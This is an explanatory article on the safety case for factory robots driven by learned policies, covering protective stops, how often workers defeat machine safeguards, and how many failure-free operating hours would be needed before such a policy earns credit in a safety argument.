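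The designer also has to assume that the policy might pick up something sharp. With the SARA shield, this assumption reduced the completed motion only from 92.6% to 92.5%. With a simpler method that adjusts speed to the arm's effective mass, completed motion fell from 83.4% to 80.4%. These figures cover several sharp shapes on the end of the arm, but not every blade the robot might find, and they don't include hazards such as dropped loads. For some of these other hazards, the only remedy is to give up the task, which can reduce productivity far more than losing a few percent of cycle time.

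Giving the policy no credit in the safety argument also saves money when the policy changes. Bajrami and colleagues found companies reluctant to change a safety concept that had passed acceptance testing, because any change requires a new risk assessment. If the safety argument relied on the policy's behaviour, each retrained version could require a new assessment.

### When workers defeat the safeguards

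In the example aisle, the protective stop interrupts the robot every two minutes. Interruptions like these reduce production and give people a reason to disable the stop, which would create a safety risk.

In a study for the German accident insurers, *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (2006), Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 safety experts and examined about 200 machines with bypassed safeguards. On average, the experts estimated that people had permanently defeated 14% of protective devices and temporarily defeated another 23%, according to *Bypassing and Defeating Protective Devices of Machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006). Respondents mostly attributed this to practical pressures, and 43% of the reasons they gave concerned time, including faster work, pressure to perform and higher production, according to the full report published by DGUV.

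According to a DGUV press release, most of the affected machines were recent and carried the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements.

A newer survey, DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, collected answers from 839 people between 2020 and 2022. They estimated that people had defeated safeguards on 27.2% of machines, including 10% where the change was permanent. This figure is not directly comparable with the 37% from 2006, because the earlier survey covered devices in metalworking and the newer one covered machines in all sectors. For wood and metal companies alone, the newer estimate is 39.6%. Both surveys rely on respondents' impressions rather than a count of machines.

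About a quarter of respondents in the newer survey knew of an accident caused by a defeated safeguard at a company they worked for or supervised. Half said a superior had known about a defeated safeguard. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news item about the survey, puts injuries in Germany at about 10,000 a year.

How often people defeat a safeguard depends heavily on its type. In the newer survey, 45% of respondents said that people frequently or permanently defeat movable guards, such as doors with interlocks, compared with 32% for fixed guards, such as fences, and 15% for devices such as light barriers. The 2006 report also found that people defeated laser scanners and light curtains comparatively rarely. These findings favour the example robot's scanner over a fenced area with a gate, although a fence may be the only protection against some hazards.

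Respondents most often named fault clearance as the task for which people defeat safeguards. If a policy keeps dropping workpieces behind a fence, workers will go through the gate more often and have more reason to bypass its lock. The policy's quality can therefore affect safety even when the safety argument doesn't rely on it, because the argument depends on the safety functions staying switched on, and frustration with the robot makes that less likely.

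A partial change can be dangerous too. Suppose a technician reduces the example robot's zone from 1.86 to 1.09 metres but leaves the speed limit at 2.0 m/s. The stops disappear and output rises by 7%. But if the policy then drives the robot towards someone walking towards it, the robot could still be moving at about 1.35 m/s when it hits them. If technicians did this to 1% of a fleet of 10,000 robots, 100 would have inadequate protection. For comparison, PL d allows up to 40 dangerous failures a year across that fleet.

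The designer can prevent this change by storing the zone and the speed limit as a pair, so that nobody can alter one without the other. Gates need a quick and safe way to clear faults. Management also matters. In the newer survey, the estimated share of machines with defeated safeguards was 33% at companies where superiors tolerated the practice and 23% where they didn't.

### Cutting the cost without giving credit

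Moving the walkway may be the cheapest solution for the example robot. If people passed the robot at 1.9 metres instead of 1.5, they would trigger no stops, and the factory would give up only 40 centimetres of floor. If there is no room, the designer can improve the robot or its safety functions.

**Faster stops** reduce the distance both the robot and the person cover. At 2.0 m/s, each tenth of a second off the braking time shortens the required distance by 0.26 metres, and each tenth off the reaction time by 0.36 metres. Cutting the braking time from 0.5 to 0.36 seconds would bring the zone just below 1.5 metres and eliminate the stops. But Bajrami and colleagues note that the drive train, the fixture and the workpiece limit how hard a robot with a heavy payload can brake.

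A faster restart would also reduce the loss. If the robot lost 4 seconds per stop instead of 8, the loss would fall to 3.3% without any change to the zone.

**Lighter arms** help where the design permits contact. For a given limit on kinetic energy, the permitted speed is

v = √(2E / m)

where E is the energy limit and m is the effective moving mass. In Thumm and colleagues' tests, the effective mass of the arm at the point of contact was about 4.3 kg, and their limit for a blunt contact with a hand was 0.49 J. Those values allow 0.48 m/s. Half the mass would allow 0.68 m/s, or 41% more.

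Padding can have a similar effect. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) reports measurements in which a padded robot could exceed the 0.16 m/s prescribed for clamping contact and stay within the force limits. Such measurements would also have to cover the worst posture and the heaviest load.

**Better certified sensing** can recover most of the time the example robot loses. Suppose a safety function measures the robot's speed and adjusts the zone to match. If the policy slows from 2.0 to 1.4 m/s for three seconds whenever someone passes, the zone shrinks below 1.5 metres and the robot doesn't have to stop. Each pass then delays the robot by 0.9 seconds instead of 8, and the hourly loss falls from 240 seconds to 27, or 0.75% of the hour.

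The safety argument still doesn't rely on the policy. If the policy doesn't slow the robot down, the zone stays large and the robot stops as before, so a mistake loses 8 seconds of production. To avoid the stop, the robot must slow down early enough for the zone to shrink before the person reaches it.

**An uncertified layer** can prevent stops by planning ahead. *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) predicts how much the safety functions will slow a robot and uses this to choose tasks. The example robot could similarly work at a machine while the aisle is busy and drive when it is clear. If waiting two seconds avoided the stop on 20 of the 30 passes, the hourly loss would fall from 240 to 120 seconds. Fewer stops would also reduce wear on the brakes and contactors.

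Such a layer must be limited to commands that the safety functions already permit. Zhong and colleagues tested this arrangement in simulation. A learned model ranked possible actions, and a fixed shield rejected any that broke its rules. Over 600 episodes, the robot's task completion rate was 7 percentage points higher than with the shield alone. The researchers recommend reporting a robot's collision rate together with how often it has to fall back on stopping, because a robot can keep its collision rate low by stopping all the time.

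## When could the policy be given some credit?

A learned policy could earn some credit if its maker stopped changing the model, limited the claim to one task and recorded enough hours without a dangerous mistake. The example robot would need anywhere from 12,000 to several million hours. Even then, credit is a poor reason to fit a weaker protective stop. Credit makes more sense for minor hazards that no safety function covers.

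### What credit could buy

A designer could use credit for the policy to install a cheaper stop. If the policy rarely caused demands on the stop, the one-level reduction in ISO 13849-1 might lower the stop's required performance level (PLr) from d to c.

The earlier formula for hidden faults shows how good the policy would have to be. At the upper limit of PL c, 10,000 single-channel stops would fail dangerously 120 times a year, compared with 40 for PL d stops. With annual tests and one demand a year on each robot, those 120 failures would lead to about 44 accidents a year, slightly more than the 40 with PL d stops and no credit for the policy. With one demand every 25 years, there would be about two.

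Giving the policy credit could help more with a hazard that no safety function covers, because the designer must otherwise assume an injury every time someone is within reach. Suppose the robot carries open trays of coolant that could irritate someone's skin if spilled. Evidence that the policy rarely tips a tray would at least give an assessor a figure to accept or reject.

Several groups support giving the policy some credit. Bloomfield and Rushby see merit in claiming some assurance for learned components, alongside their own approach. Winther and Fredriksen (*Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, 2025) prefer to keep safety outside the AI, but they describe AMLAS, a six-stage method for building safety arguments about machine-learned components. IEC 61508 also encourages evidence from statistical testing and service experience, according to Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (*Reusing Operational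 Evidence After Context Changes*, 2026).

### How many hours the evidence takes

If dangerous mistakes occur at random at a rate *r*, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*rT*). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below *r*, the maker needs a mistake-free run so long that a policy with rate *r* would have only a 5% chance of achieving it:

e^(−*rT*) = 0.05, so *T* = ln 20 / *r* ≈ 3 / *r*

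| Claim | Rate per hour | Hours without a dangerous mistake | Robots running for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than one demand a year | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 12,000 | 3 |
| Below the upper limit of PL a | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 7 or 8 |
| At the IEC 61508 limit for an ordinary controller | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 75 |
| Below the upper limit of PL d | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 750 |

A year here means 4,000 operating hours. The performance levels are included only for comparison, since a policy outside the safety functions doesn't have a performance level. For the coolant tray, 30,000 hours might be enough, but the designer would want at least the 3 million hours for a hazard that could kill someone.

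The policy is also unlikely to pass unless its true rate of dangerous mistakes is far below the claimed rate, *r*. If the two rates are equal, it has a 5% chance of finishing the test without a dangerous mistake. For a 90% chance, its true rate has to be about 1/28 of the claimed rate. A single dangerous mistake raises the required test time from 3/*r* to about 4.7/*r* hours, or 474,000 hours for a claim of 10⁻⁵ per hour.

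Published tests of robot policies are far shorter. Even 12,000 hours is 2,300 times as long as the factory run that Kim and colleagues reported. Two of the run's 324 cable operations failed because a cable wasn't fully inserted, but these failures are weak evidence about danger to people. *Habilis-β* (2026) counts how often a human has to intervene after a timeout or an emergency stop during continuous runs, which typically last an hour, but these interventions aren't demands either.

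Other studies count attempts instead of hours. *HAF-VLA* (2026) reports ten real-robot runs per task and gives a 95% interval of 0% to 28% for the success rate of a model that never succeeded. By the same calculation, ten perfect runs would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 28%.

Simulation can somewhat reduce the amount of real-world testing. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines many simulated tests with a few real ones, using matched pairs to correct the simulator's bias. The method needed 20–25% fewer hardware tests to reach similar bounds on average performance. Rare dangerous mistakes are harder to bound than average performance, and even a 25% saving would leave 225,000 of the 300,000 hours.

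### Conservative Bayesian inference

The 3/*r* rule uses only the test results. Engineers usually know more about a system, and Bayesian inference combines what they believed beforehand (the "prior") with what they observe. But nobody can justify a complete prior, which would assign a probability to every possible failure rate. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only one or two beliefs that can be defended, then uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with them.

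Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, explain a version that needs a single number, the probability *P* that the system will never cause a mishap through its design. Suppose the system has run without a mishap, and the assessor wants to know about a future period *k* times as long. The probability that this period will also be free of mishaps is at least the smallest value of

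[*P* + (1 − *P*) *y*^(*k*+1)] / [*P* + (1 − *P*) *y*]

for any *y* between 0 and 1. Here *y* is the chance that a flawed system would have survived the past period. If *y* is near 0, the past period would have exposed the flaw. If *y* is near 1, the flaw shows up so rarely that it probably won't cause a mishap in the future period either. The worst case lies in between: a flaw rare enough to have escaped notice but common enough to matter later.

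The table uses the figures that Bishop and colleagues calculated for 95% confidence, and applies them to a robot with 12,000 hours behind it:

| Prior confidence that the system will never cause a mishap | Future period as a multiple of the past | Future hours covered |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 10 | 120,000 |
| 92% | 5 | 60,000 |
| 82% | 1 | 12,000 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 2,400 |
| 7% | 0.04 | 480 |

Bloomfield and Rushby use the same reasoning for conventional software. If engineers are 95% confident from their analysis that the software has no dangerous faults, then after *n* hours without failure, another 10*n* are likely. Without that confidence, there is only an even chance of another *n*.

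### Bootstrapping

Bootstrapping, which means making a series of short-term claims, shortens the initial test further. An airliner type may need to avoid catastrophic failures for 10⁹ flying hours, but Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the few aircraft in service in the first year might fly only 10⁵. With the tenfold multiplier, 10⁴ hours of tests are enough to start. The first year's experience then supports the claim for the second year, when more aircraft are flying. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes the same process with six-month steps.

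This approach can fail if the fleet grows too fast. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, five vehicles run for 24 months without a mishap, for a total of 120 vehicle-months. With 92% prior confidence, that experience covers another 600 vehicle-months of operation. Five vehicles would use those up in ten years, but a fleet that adds ten vehicles a month would use them up in about ten months. If the fleet instead adds three vehicles a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the period covered never falls below 15 months.

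During a staged deployment, the maker of a robot with a protective stop can keep the full PL d stop in place, so workers don't bear the risk of an unproven policy. That isn't possible for the coolant tray, because no safety function covers it. The maker would have to collect the trial hours with people kept away or with a harmless liquid.

### Why learned policies may not qualify

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that machine-learned components may not qualify for conservative Bayesian inference. That method's prior confidence is supposed to come from engineers checking requirements, specifications and code against each other, and nobody can check a policy's weights in the same way.

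The method offers little unless the prior is high. With a prior of 7%, the maker needs 25 hours of past operation for each hour it wants to cover. The policies in *SafeVLA-Bench* broke safety rules in a large share of simulated runs, so even 7% seems generous for a policy like those.

Assessors can claim that a channel almost never fails instead of claiming that it never fails. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) call a channel "quasi-perfect" if it fails so rarely that it would probably not fail during its service life. In their example, a reactor protection channel faces 100 demands in 50 years, so a failure probability of one in 10,000 per demand gives 99% confidence of no failures. They reserve this claim for a very simple channel and presume that the system's other, more complex channel contains faults.

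The requirement is much stricter for a robot that meets people all day. A fleet of 10,000 robots, each with 16,000 approaches per year, would have 3.2 billion approaches in 20 years. For 99% confidence of no dangerous mistakes in that time, the policy could make a dangerous mistake in at most about three of every trillion approaches.

Bishop and colleagues are more hopeful about vehicles that do limited tasks in factories and mines, which are more like the example robot than self-driving cars are. But much of their optimism comes from simple safety monitors that engineers can verify thoroughly. On the example robot, that would mean confidence in the protective stop, which wouldn't justify weakening it.

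The method also allows no confidence in future operation after a single mishap, because the mishap proves that the system isn't perfect and so reduces *P* to zero.

### When the model changes

Retraining changes the policy on which the hours were recorded. Bishop and colleagues assume that neither the vehicle nor its use changes. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) likewise restricts its results to the time between significant updates, such as further training or a new decision threshold. If a maker retrained the policy every month, each version would run for about 333 hours per robot. Collecting 300,000 hours on one version would then take 900 robots, instead of 75 robots over a year.

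A maker may want to reuse the old version's record on the grounds that the new version is at least as good. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) found in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* that this can be too optimistic even if the new version is certain to be no worse. Suppose the old version was equally likely to be perfect or to fail on one demand in ten, the new version is equally likely to be perfect or to fail on one in 1,000, and each passes 1,000 tests. Judged only on its own tests, the old version is almost certainly perfect, but the new one still has about a 27% chance of being imperfect, because a version that fails on one demand in 1,000 has about a 37% chance of passing all the tests.

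A version that failed one time in ten would almost certainly have failed at least one test, so the old version now looks perfect. But a version that fails one time in 1,000 has a 37% chance of passing them all, so the new version still has a 27% chance of being flawed. An assessor who used the old version's prior for the new one would overlook that risk.

Usually the assessor also has some doubt about the improvement. If the old version fails on one demand in 100,000 and the assessor is 99% sure that the new one is no worse, the conservative estimate before any new tests is about one failure in 100 demands, nearly all of it due to the 1% doubt. Bishop and colleagues warn that repairs to a learned system may make its failure rate go up and down without lasting improvement.

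The obvious remedy is to freeze the model. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026), which is about language models rather than robot policies, recommends that a reliability claim name the version, the conditions of use and the changes that trigger reassessment. A robot maker could apply the same rule by giving each new version no credit until it has enough hours of its own.

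That works for a software claim but not for a weaker stop. A robot may last 20 years, but its policy may be out of date within months. If the designer fits a PL c stop because of one version's record, the robot will no longer have the stop it needs when the next version arrives without a record.

### When the site changes or demands cluster

Operating hours from one factory may not apply in another. *SAFECAST* (2026) lists clutter, lighting, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions among the changes that can make a previously successful policy fail. Detectors meant to predict such failures can also become unreliable in new conditions, giving warnings late or missing them.

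Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues calculated how much earlier evidence counts when a system stays the same but its surroundings change. In their example, a self-driving car moves from winter to summer operation, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios then replace only about 120 summer ones, and the benefit levels off as the winter record grows. The figures would be different for a robot, but one moved to a new site is likely to need substantial testing there.

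A narrower claim makes it easier to test the policy under conditions that match its use. *ROBOGATE* (2026) derives limits for one arm on pick-and-place tasks, such as a maximum object mass of 0.94 kg, and recommends monitoring the success rate over the last 100 cycles. This monitoring can detect a policy that has started dropping things, but it can't support a claim about rare dangers. At one cycle every three minutes, a robot completes 80,000 cycles a year, so one dangerous mistake a year would hardly affect the success rate.

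Even at a single site, operating hours may provide less evidence than their number suggests. If 75 robots run in one warehouse for a year, they collect 300,000 hours but go through only two stocktakings, when there are crowded aisles and stepladders. A policy that behaves dangerously in those conditions could have a clean record for months.

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) proposes that assessors include their doubt about whether test outcomes are independent. When Salako and Muhammad did this, more failure-free operation increased confidence at first but eventually reduced it towards zero. A very long run without failures may mean that the system is good, or that conditions stayed easy. Recording the conditions and deliberately testing the difficult ones is therefore more useful than just adding hours of operation.

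### When the logs record stops instead of demands

A robot's log records activations of the stop but doesn't show which of them were demands. At forty activations per eight-hour shift, the log would contain 60,000 after 12,000 hours. To claim fewer than one demand a year, the maker has to show that none of them was necessary. If one was, the 95% limit rises to about 1.6 demands a year.

The maker could count every activation near a person as a demand, but then the policy would never get credit. Otherwise, the maker has to work out whether each stop was needed. Salako and Muhammad explain that a safe outcome after braking doesn't show this, so an analyst has to use data recorded beforehand to reconstruct what would have happened without braking. The reconstruction depends on a model of what the robot and the person would have done next, and it may not be conclusive.

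Missing detail can make even a cautious analysis too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad compared analyses of a safety monitor's record in which one failure followed about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions. Restoring 95% confidence took about 10¹³ further correct decisions in an analysis that distinguished missed dangers from false alarms, but only about a thousandth as many in analyses that combined them. A maker that wants to claim credit should therefore record the policy's commands, the positions of people and the type of each error from the first day.

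### Guarantees that belong to something else

Some recent studies provide statistical guarantees close to those in machinery standards, but not for the policy. Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, used two cameras and learned models to predict where a person's body will be, with a margin for error based on the models' past mistakes. A shield stopped the robot if it could touch any part of that region. They bounded the rate of dangerous failures at 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour with 99.999% confidence, just inside the range for PL d.

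The paper describes this as necessary but not sufficient for PL d, and it applies only to conditions like those in the test data. The person in that data spends 2.3 minutes of each hour in the robot's workspace. If the failure rate is proportional to that time, it would be about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ for someone who works beside the robot continuously, which is in the range of PL a. The method also assumes that only one person is present.

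Similarly, *X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) gives a probabilistic guarantee against collisions by restricting any policy to actions within a region that its software has checked. In both cases, the guarantee comes from the safeguard, so a designer could use such results to argue for a better safety function while still giving the policy no credit.

### Does zero credit discourage improvement?

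A fair objection to the no-credit approach is that it gives makers no reason within the safety argument to improve the policy, since a careful policy and a reckless one get the same bound.

Makers still have a commercial reason to improve the policy, because fewer stops mean more output. A better policy also makes injury less likely, since the stop can fail. Partial credit would create a worse incentive, because the maker could use the improvement to justify a cheaper stop. With a PL c stop and one demand on it a year, workers would gain nothing from the better policy.

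The objection is stronger for hazards that don't trigger a stop. A policy that handles trays of coolant carelessly may finish its work just as quickly as a careful one, so being careful improves neither the safety argument nor the production figures. For these hazards, it makes sense to ask the maker for evidence about the policy, even if the evidence is too weak to earn the policy any credit.

### Rewarding fewer stops

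Winther and Fredriksen propose a compromise in which an independent safety function is solely responsible for safety. The AI's mistakes become a reliability problem because they trigger that function too often. The policy's quality then affects how many stops the owner can expect, but the stop still has to meet PL d. Winther and Fredriksen argue that requiring the AI itself to be safe would limit what it can do, whereas this arrangement allows it to keep learning in service.

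One suggestion for an existing machine is to keep the old controller as a fallback. In every control cycle, a monitor selects either the policy or the old controller to run the machine. On the example robot, a scripted driving routine could take over whenever the policy kept heading for people. The designer would have to show that neither the policy nor the monitor can interfere with the protective stop, but wouldn't have to show that either is safe.

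Measuring the policy is also much easier. If the robot stops ten times an hour, ten hours of operation give about 100 stops, which is enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 20%. A few more shifts would cover busy and quiet periods. After retraining, the owner can repeat the count within a week.

A policy might trigger fewer stops because it gives people more room, or because it has started carrying loads that block the scanner's view. The owner should check which it is before treating a lower stop count as an improvement.
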